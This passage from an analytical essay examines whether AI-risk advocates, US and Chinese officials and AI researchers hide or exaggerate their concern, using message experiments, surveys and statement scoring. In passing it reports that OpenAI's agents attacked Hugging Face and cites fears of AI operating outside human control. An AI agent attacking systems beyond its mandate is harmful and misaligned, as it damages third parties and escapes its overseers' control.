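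habryka tells a similar story about the whole field. He says that for about five years, people working on AI governance were the loudest voices urging others not to discuss extinction in public. In 2023 some people ignored them and published open letters, and he thinks this is what moved policy. But he admits that ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have made the difference, and that people who spoke earlier might have been laughed out of the room.

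To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary only the message. For example, they could randomly send each legislator's office one of two letters asking for the same safety tests. One letter would mention extinction and the other only cyberattacks. They could then compare how many offices in each group agreed to a meeting.

### Testing messages on the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did vary the message, but tested it on the public rather than politicians. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a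 representative.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose among messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call every message important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. A message picked as most compelling 1,000 times and as least compelling 1,000 times would have scored around zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six.

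Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. They recommend that advocates talk first about jobs and children, then use the public's anger to win safety tests, audits and liability rules that could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

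That seems a decent reason not to open a leaflet with extinction. But the scores are relative, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. They also don't measure belief, since someone might think extinction likely and still find a message about her children's jobs more moving. The experiment didn't test the central claim of people who soften their message, that a speaker who mentions extinction loses credibility on everything else. It also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what campaigners could say. The main authors all work for campaigning, communications or policy organisations.

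In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares doubts that the plan would work even if the public responded. A law against deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and he thinks there may not be time to lead people gradually from one problem to the other. He also expects listeners to notice when speakers argue for a cause they consider secondary. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that a campaign could stall at something like age limits for chatbots, but they think politicians won't act at all unless the public cares.

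### Emphasis or concealment?

Choosing which risk to mention first is different from hiding a belief. A useful test is whether the audience would be surprised to learn what the speaker thinks. If a campaigner asks for safety tests but says she would prefer a complete stop, her audience already knows her view. But if an adviser who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone tells a senator that there are "some tail risks", the senator would probably be surprised to learn that estimate.

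The surprise has to concern something that matters to the audience's decision. One of Leahy and Alfour's critics noted that people who don't know he takes iron supplements have a false belief about him, but he hasn't deceived them in any way that matters. Similarly, a parent deciding whether to let her son use a chatbot may not need to know what a campaigner thinks about extinction, but a legislator deciding whether current safety rules are enough does.

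Soares's own test is stricter. He asks whether speakers have communicated the core of the situation and how dire they think it is, so answering honestly when asked isn't enough. OliviaJ describes a related problem, which she calls the "missing mood". An adviser may tell a senator that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and believe both, but not sound like someone who thinks everyone might die. The senator would then underestimate how worried the adviser was, even though she had said nothing false.

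The same test applies to exaggeration. If a campaigner tells audiences to expect extinction but privately puts the risk at 1%, those audiences would be surprised to learn that estimate. A campaigner who claims to be deeply worried about jobs but cares mainly about extinction is exaggerating one concern and concealing another.

### How softened statements add up

Softening can also produce pluralistic ignorance, even if each person softens only a little. Suppose everyone in a field privately puts the risk at 30% and at first assumes the others do too. Each speaker picks a number halfway between their own belief and the last figure they heard, then subtracts 5 points to sound moderate. The first says 25%, the second 22.5% and the third about 21%. Later statements settle near 20%, which is 10 points below what everyone believes, although each speaker subtracted only 5. If everyone instead added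 5 points to sound serious, public statements would settle near 40%.

An outsider who averaged these statements would get the field's views wrong, and so would a new researcher trying to work out whether her own 30% estimate was unusual. Leahy and Alfour seem to have met this problem when people told them they were in the minority, though they would have heard the same thing if they really were.

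A survey could help distinguish these cases by asking researchers separately how likely they think a catastrophe is, what policy they would want if every country would comply, and what policy they would support now. Greenblatt's answers would show both great fear and support for regulation, which don't contradict each other. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post said he would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think it was very important for everyone to say so publicly. A count of public calls for a pause would have missed him until someone challenged him to speak.

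## Comparing what governments and politicians say in public and in private

Governments have strong reasons to hide concern about AI. A president who says that AI might escape human control can move markets, alarm voters and weaken his position against a foreign rival. It is hard to study whether leaders hide such concern, because few people hear what a head of government says in private, and those who do may repeat it selectively.

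### What a government gains by sounding unworried

The most public-spirited motive for hiding concern is to avoid an attention hazard, but a more ordinary one is money. The Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026) reported that data centres accounted for nearly all US economic growth last winter and spring. Companies that depend on AI make up about 70% of the Nasdaq 100 by weight. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, told the newspaper that share prices could plausibly fall by 30% or more, which could easily cause a recession. A president therefore has a reason to sound calm about AI, whatever he believes about the risk of extinction.

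A government may also want to appear not to need a deal. Suppose two governments are negotiating limits on AI, and a deal is worth 10 to one of them if it is frightened and 4 if it isn't. The other can demand a large concession, which would reduce the first government's gain by 7, or a small one, which would reduce it by 3. The first government would accept the large one only if it were frightened. If it is frightened but seems calm, it gets the deal for the small concession and gains 7 instead of 3. But if both governments act calm, each may conclude that the other doesn't want a deal and decide not to propose one.

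A leader who warns voters of a danger also invites them to ask what he has done about it. Politicians out of power can gain from asking that question. Less than two months before the midterm elections, Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said that Republicans "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Morelle may well have been worried, but he had a reason to sound worried even if he wasn't.

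### Provoking a race or losing one

An official who plays down AI risk because of a race with a rival may be trying to avoid provoking the race or to avoid losing it. If he wants to avoid provoking it, he must think the rival hasn't really started. He would then be vague about how powerful AI is, and speak more frankly to his own legislature in private than to foreigners. If he wants to avoid losing, he thinks the rival is already racing and worries that people at home will slow his side down. He would then talk constantly about the rival and hide his fear of AI mainly from voters and legislators.

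In 2026, American leaders' public statements about AI were almost entirely about the danger of losing the race. When reporters asked Donald Trump in September whether the pace of AI worried him, he said he had no concerns except that the US would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, acknowledged the risks of "imperfect alignment" but judged moving too slowly to be riskier.

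These officials may believe what they say, since a person can think AI is dangerous and losing to China is worse. None of them said he was keeping quiet to avoid starting a race, though anyone with that motive probably wouldn't say so. But an administration trying to keep a rival from noticing AI would be unlikely to put the words "Super Intelligence" into the names of a task force and a testing centre, as this one has. Nor would a government that wanted to hide its concern from China have shown interest in negotiating safeguards with it, as the administration did during Trump's visit to Beijing in the spring.

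### Reports of private conversations

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares recounts an elected official privately sharing his fears about AI at a dinner in 2025 or earlier. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that". He feared that AI systems would improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe people out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

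If Soares remembers this correctly, the guests were softening their message for someone who was already more frightened than they sounded. Each side may have been waiting for the other to speak first, as in pluralistic ignorance. But Soares doesn't name the official and says he isn't free to share all the details, so readers can't compare the remark with the official's public statements, which may have been just as blunt.

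Soares also wanted to show that politicians are ready for blunt talk, and he was promoting a book that depended on it. He says people sometimes tell him that officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear. An official at dinner with people who fear extinction also has a reason to exaggerate his own fear.

Some members of Congress privately praised the book, but by mid-2025 none of them would endorse it publicly. This difference is hard to interpret. The book argues that nobody should build superintelligence, and a member could be very worried about AI without wanting to support that policy in print. Some may also have praised the book out of politeness.

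### What officials say in confidence

A survey can put the same questions to far more officials than one dinner guest can. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, some as under secretaries, generals or senior White House staff. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

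The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' referrals, and offered $150 for completing the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI important.

The published report paraphrases the main questions about risk:

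| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more, and most gave a lower figure |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |
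| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said below 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to say |

The report's most prominent result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Only about 25 clearly thought the risk was too high, because they put it in a higher range than their limit. Another 22 put the risk in a lower range, and 9 put both in the same range, which could include someone who thought the risk was 1% and would accept 4%.

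The report's discussion goes further and claims that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 45% of the 56 do. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was 33%. Even if every respondent was sincere, someone who read only these summaries would think the group was more alarmed than it was.

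Including the people who declined to take part could also change the result a great deal. If all 111 respondents answered the question about losing control, about 97 of them put the chance at 10% or higher. If everyone else the institute invited would have put it below 10%, the share among all 350 would be only 28%. This assumption is extreme, but the survey can't show how far it is from the truth.

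The survey was confidential but not anonymous. The institute promised not to attribute answers to anyone, but 16 respondents gave theirs in an interview. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged socially acceptable answers, though they doubt it affected the totals. Comparing the interviews with the other 95 responses could test this, but with so few interviews, only a difference of about 26 percentage points or more would clearly exceed chance. A list experiment would need far more respondents than the survey had.

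The answers suggest that the official line leaves out a good deal of disagreement. Asked to choose between speed and safety, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% wanted a balance. Someone who knew only the Pentagon's strategy would probably have expected more support for speed. But the answers don't show that officials hide concern, because nobody compared them with the same people's public statements. Many respondents had also left government or never worked at the Pentagon, so they may not have been holding anything back at work.

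Local officials make a useful comparison because their survey answers won't prompt a foreign government to start a crash AI programme. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew random samples of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, so recruitment depended less on an existing interest in AI.

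The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Most officials expected more surveillance and misinformation, and 56% thought AI would make war between great powers more likely. The two surveys covered different officials, and worrying about AI had become more respectable by 2023, so part of the rise could reflect greater willingness to express concern.

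Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the likely harms but disagreed about policy. A politician's opposition to regulation is therefore poor evidence that he is unconcerned. Many officials may also have no firm view to hide, since 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. However, the survey is three years old and covered harms like job losses and surveillance, not extinction.

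### Scoring what Congress says

Public statements are much easier to collect than confidential answers. *What Washington Says About AGI* covered every member of Congress for a few hundred dollars. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for each member's public statements about AI, then GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

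Of the 21 members of Congress listed as taking AGI seriously, seven (six Republicans and one Democrat) were concerned wholly or mainly about losing to China. Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that if the US fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". These seven had noticed how powerful AI might become, and it made them want the US to develop it faster.

The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. The charts sensibly omit them instead of scoring them as unconcerned, but readers of a summary saying that about 20 of 535 members take AGI seriously may still assume that the others don't. If one in five of the silent members privately did, the true number would be about 51.

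The scores for the remaining members do count some silence as low concern. On the China scale, a member gets 0 either for never mentioning China when discussing AI or for saying China is irrelevant. The score for existential risk depends on how much concern a member's statements reflect, so someone who often talks about AI and jobs but keeps quiet about extinction would score low even if extinction frightened her more. A better scale would distinguish between denying a risk, dismissing it as small and not mentioning it.

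Two politicians' later actions show how much the scores could miss. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, isn't on the list of 21, but in September 2026 she called for a special session of Congress on AI. Either her view had changed or she hadn't expressed it clearly enough for the models to detect. The list describes Senator Elissa Slotkin as mostly worried about losing to China, but in March 2026 she introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic spying and nuclear weapons.

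High scores can mislead as well. A commenter who had recently started working in politics warned that members may say they are concerned about something and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has flaws that can serve as an excuse. The author spot-checked the scores and thought they were reasonable but noisy, though more accurate scores would still measure only what members say.

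### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026, politicians had an unusually strong reason to say what they thought about AI. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction, reporters asked everyone from Trump to ordinary members of Congress about the danger.

Trump denied being worried, but the Los Angeles Times reported that he privately feared public "hysteria" over AI could jolt the stock market. He was apparently concealing a fear about the economy. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, likewise describes a private debate in the administration about whether AI could destabilise the economy. Neither report is evidence that Trump privately fears extinction.

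Even Trump's public position was less absolute than the word "hoax" suggests. He used it for the idea that AI or robots would take over the world, and in the same phone call he said that "we have to be careful" and should act prudently, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

His advisers reportedly disagreed with one another. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about AI improving itself unchecked, while most of the administration wanted to go faster. Bessent had said publicly that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't. He could sincerely hold both views, and someone who thinks a danger is real but unavoidable may see little point in talking about it. However, the source is one unnamed person from an industry that was lobbying the government,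 and may have wanted Bessent to seem sympathetic.

Other accounts describe private alarm about cyberattacks. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) reports, citing unnamed insiders, that Anthropic's Mythos model caused days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said under his own name that Mythos had "spooked the federal government". In June, Trump ordered a framework for overseeing the release of the most advanced models, and its details remain classified. In November, his task force discussed how to get banks and energy companies to report attacks by AI. The administration takes some AI dangers seriously, but it could do all this without believing AI will take over the world.

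Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the government's testing centre for AI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials, who wouldn't give their names, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings. But the centre has also lost staff, has no permanent leader and gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It could have stopped publishing for those reasons even if its results were reassuring.

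Within three days of Coxon's resignation, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. The cascade that may have encouraged people at AI companies to speak up could have had the same effect in Congress. But in the most candid private remark that Solender reports, the senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

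This lawmaker was calmer in private than much of the party was in public, and may have asked for anonymity to avoid contradicting colleagues. The remark is also direct evidence for what advocates had told each other about Washington, that talking about extinction can make a speaker less credible. One lawmaker's remark can't show how common either pattern is, but a researcher who collected only private fears would have missed it.

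Inaction didn't show that the alarmed members were insincere. Johnson controlled what the House voted on, the House had only four days left in session before the election, and members disagreed about what to do. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate talks on a bipartisan bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself. Someone frightened of AI might well oppose a law they thought would do nothing.

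The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, which will give them a chance to show that they meant it. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, promised in September to make AI a priority. Trump could veto whatever they pass, so the bills they bring to a vote will be better evidence of their concern than the laws enacted. If they lose interest now that the election is over, some of them were probably exaggerating.

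### What China's quiet could mean

Americans often justify playing down AI risk by saying that China is racing to build AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that claims about a race went beyond the evidence, and that neither official Chinese statements nor Chinese investment clearly showed a national effort to reach AGI first. On this view, Chinese leaders say little about winning a race to superintelligence because they are mainly trying to spread useful AI through the economy.

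The opposing view is that China is staying quiet for strategic reasons. China depends partly on foreign chips, and boasting about superintelligence could lead the US to tighten its export controls. A government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals while its laboratories worked on something more ambitious. But this would be hiding ambition, which is different from hiding fear, and a Chinese leader might do either, both or neither.

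Chinese progress since 2025 doesn't settle the question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3 in 2026, but companies competing for customers could have narrowed it without any government plan to reach AGI. One respondent to the survey thought the decisive contest might be over whose models other countries adopt, which would fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's account.

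Official statements from September 2026 are just as ambiguous. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune. Chinese officials may think superintelligence is far off, may not want to be seen joining a contest to build it, or may simply prefer the ordinary name. Both governments evidently saw some value in talking, although Trump had rejected calls to use the meeting to negotiate limits on the most advanced models.

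China could also exaggerate its concern. If it is behind the US in AI, it gains more from an agreement to slow down, so American officials may discount even a sincere Chinese warning. A Chinese offer to accept inspections of its data centres would be more convincing.

### Telling concealment from indifference

An official who says nothing about AI risk may be frightened or may never think about it, and his speeches won't show which. The two kinds of official should behave differently when nobody is watching:

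| Evidence | An indifferent official | An official hiding fear |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for briefings on the danger | Asks after bad headlines, if at all | Keeps asking when the news is quiet |
| Safety measures that voters and rivals won't notice | Doesn't bother with them | Supports them, because they don't reveal his fear |
| Private talks with a rival government | Sticks to trade and chips | Raises the danger or suggests limits on both sides |
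| Life after leaving office | Still says little | Speaks more openly |

Each of these signs has other possible explanations. Retired officials may become more outspoken because they have learned more or are promoting a book. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking serving and retired officials the same questions in confidence, then comparing the answers with what each group says in public. If both groups were equally worried in confidence but only the retired officials said so publicly, the serving officials' jobs would be the most likely reason for their silence.

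Support for quiet safety measures is probably the most useful sign, because it also helps to identify exaggeration. A politician who only wants to look worried gains nothing from a measure that nobody hears about. By this test, Trump's classified framework is evidence of real concern in his administration about what advanced models can do, though the secrecy makes it hard to tell how much it requires. In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, publicly demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators. This was seven weeks before an election, so the demand could have come from fear, campaigning or both.

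## Testing surveys of AI researchers

Two widely quoted surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that half of its respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same researcher could honestly have given both answers, so the difference doesn't show that the first group was exaggerating or that the second was hiding something.

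### A probability and a priority

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the first survey, and a team at University College London (UCL) ran the second.

| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | Authors who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 99,516 AI researchers |
| Replies | 2,778, or 15% of working addresses | 4,260, or 4% |
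| Question | The probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median 5%, mean 16% | Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers |

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes people who started the survey and didn't finish.

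Researchers can see a serious risk of extinction from AI without naming it as their main worry. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe people out and a 90% chance that fake videos will damage the next election. She may well name fake videos as her main worry, because that harm is more likely and will arrive sooner. If every researcher thought as she does, all of them would report a serious risk of extinction in a survey that asked for its probability, but none would put it first in a survey that asked for their main worry. AI Impacts' own respondents showed some of this pattern. When they rated eleven worrying scenarios, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

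Asking researchers for a single worry also makes every worry look rare. The UCL team sorted the answers into 50 categories, and even the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Job losses accounted for 7.1% and environmental harm for 1.3%. The 3% for extinction doesn't show that researchers aren't worried about it, any more than the 1.3% shows that they hardly care about the environment.

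The figure also depends on how the coders categorized the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment and that the 3% gives an incomplete picture. Separate categories covered worries about alignment and control (4.0% of answers) and loss of human agency (1.0%). The coders put one answer, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", under general safety. Some answers were in more than one category, so adding the shares gives only a maximum. At most 8.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, control or loss of agency. Even with the categories for general safety and advanced AI included, the total is at most 12%.

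### Wording and dates

AI Impacts gave different versions of its extinction question to randomly chosen groups. The median answer to the version in the table was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another version covered only extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10% and its mean 19.4%. Answers to the second version shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably made extinction easier to imagine.

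Showing respondents examples can change their answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how they were asked. Their estimates were much lower if they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some of those who answered 5% may have meant only that extinction is unlikely but they can't rule it out.

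A survey report can also misstate the question people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after a critic objected.

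The date and wording of a survey also need checking, as AI Impacts' latest results show. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 survey was larger. Among the 1,489 people who answered the extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

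The survey doesn't establish that researchers have doubled their estimate, because one of the 2023 versions had already produced a median of 10% and the mean has barely risen. The sample may also differ, since only about a tenth of the people contacted replied this time. Respondents answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the survey can't show how researchers reacted to the attack.

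A more recent survey may reflect their reaction. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions differed, and a reader would need to compare the samples before calling it a trend.

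### The people who didn't reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions in 2023 and refused to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would one day build machines that could outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for the question about whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity, but the three questions about extinction don't contain that assumption.

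If many unconcerned researchers refused as Dietterich did, the survey would overstate concern. Suppose 300 out of 900 researchers are concerned. If 20% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the others reply, there will be 60 replies from each group, so half of the respondents will be concerned, although the true share is one third.

The bias could also go the other way. Concerned employees of AI companies might avoid surveys to protect their jobs. If 600 of the 900 are concerned but are half as likely to reply as the rest, the survey will again find that half are concerned, even though the true share is two thirds.

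In general, if a share s of respondents are concerned, and concerned people are k times as likely to reply as others, the true share is

s / (s + k(1 − s))

| How likely concerned people are to reply, compared with others | True share if the survey finds 50% | True share if the survey finds 3.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely | 20% | 0.9% |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 1.7% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 3.4% |
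| Half as likely | 67% | 6.6% |
| A quarter as likely | 80% | 12% |

Non-response can't explain most of the gap between the two surveys. For a true share of 50% to show up as 3.4%, researchers who worried most about extinction would have to be about 28 times less likely to reply than everyone else. The difference between the questions is a much better explanation.

AI Impacts tried to limit the bias in its survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the project paid each respondent $50. It looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. This fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that busy senior people were probably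 less likely to reply. She ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her.

The missing industry researchers may not matter much, since those who replied gave the same median as academics, 5%. But comparing jobs and citations can't show whether respondents were more worried than colleagues with similar jobs who didn't reply. Earlier surveys had the same problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents to a 2019 survey were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be academics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' first survey, acknowledges that it couldn't rule out bias from unmeasured characteristics.

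AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey, has better evidence on this point. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall only from 50% to about 43%. Most probably left for other reasons, since extinction didn't come up until the third page. This calculation doesn't cover people who never opened the survey, some of whom may have recognised AI Impacts' name and known what to expect.

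Grace also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was the same 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction. This is good evidence that people already worried about extinction didn't produce the overall median. But it also suggests that many respondents had no settled belief to report, and someone who has barely thought about a question may pick 5% because it sounds modest.

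The results for people who had thought more are less clear. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%. In one of the paper's tables, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another, the same group's median for that outcome is 5%. Unless the tables define the group differently, they can't both be right, so the 71% should be checked against the data before anyone quotes it.

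The most direct way to study non-response is to go back to people who didn't reply. Müller and Bostrom did this for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* after one invited expert called their questionnaire biased and refused to answer. They chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, but only three answered. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, the opposite of what the critics would have predicted. But three people are too few to settle anything. A researcher who offered a random sample of non-respondents several hundred dollars each might learn more.

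### Answering for the headline

An expert who knows that a survey will be in the news may change her answer to influence the coverage. AI Impacts' respondents had reasons to do this in both directions, since some wanted AI to progress faster and others wanted it to slow down. In a subgroup of 671, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Someone who believes that may give a low estimate of the risk to calm the public.

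Wild exaggeration by a few people mainly affects a survey's mean, while people near the middle can change the median a lot by shading their answers modestly. Suppose 40 researchers put the risk of extinction at 1%, 20 put it at 5% and 40 put it at 20%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9.4%. If ten of the most worried say 90% to get attention, the mean rises to 16.4% and the median doesn't change. But if 15 of the 20 in the middle say 20%, the median rises to 20%, and if they say 1% instead, it drops to 1%.

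The claim that half of researchers put the risk at 5% or more has a similar weakness. People like round numbers, so someone who believes the chance is 4% may write 5% and be counted as concerned.

AI Impacts' surveys offer some weak evidence against widespread shading. The first, in 2016, became one of the most discussed papers of the following year, so many later respondents could have expected publicity. If publicity had made people exaggerate or hide their concern, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome should have changed, but it was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. However, the two kinds of shading could have cancelled out, or the effect of publicity could have offset a real change in belief.

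An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could truthfully tell a random half of the sample that their answers will appear in the published results, and tell the other half that theirs will only be used to improve the questions. If the first half gave higher risk estimates, some people were probably exaggerating for the public. Rewarding accurate forecasts wouldn't help much, because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

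### Anonymity, employers and named panels

AI Impacts promised to anonymise its results, but it also emailed each researcher a private link. An employee of an AI company might worry that the link could identify her. If her employer forbids staff to talk about the company's risks, her safest choice is not to reply. Such rules might help explain why so few people in industry answered, although they may just have been busy. UCL's survey has a similar gap, since more than three-quarters of its respondents worked in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to find out as companies, which have reasons to be secretive, do more of the research.

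Anonymity also doesn't make a group representative. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, five times AI Impacts' median for 2023, and the mean was 34%, about twice AI Impacts' mean. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers could include nuclear war. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger was that people would lose control of their future, which the respondent said might not be bad.

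The organisers pointed out that these people had mostly chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high. The results cover only the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, and the lowest answer was 5%. Someone who privately thought the risk was 1% might not have been invited, might have refused publication or might have been embarrassed to say so. Social pressure could well lead people in this group to exaggerate the risk.

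The audience at a public event can be more worried about AI than AI researchers are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports that the median answer to a version of AI Impacts' question was between 40% and 60% among people who came to an event at Harvard. Anyone who compared this result with researchers' answers without looking at who was sampled might think that the researchers were hiding most of their fear.

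Putting experts' names on a study changes their incentives in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. These estimates can't be compared with probabilities of extinction, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a cyberattack that did that much damage but killed nobody would count.

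Of the 826 people the researchers first invited, 163 completed the study. The other 109 of the 272 experts volunteered or joined through later outreach, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Many of the experts are also named as authors on the paper, including Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the 2026 survey of national security officials. Readers can't tell who gave which answer, so no expert has to defend a particular number. But an expert who thinks the risks are small may not want to be named on a paper that reports large ones, and one who stays as an author has something to gain if the paper gets attention.

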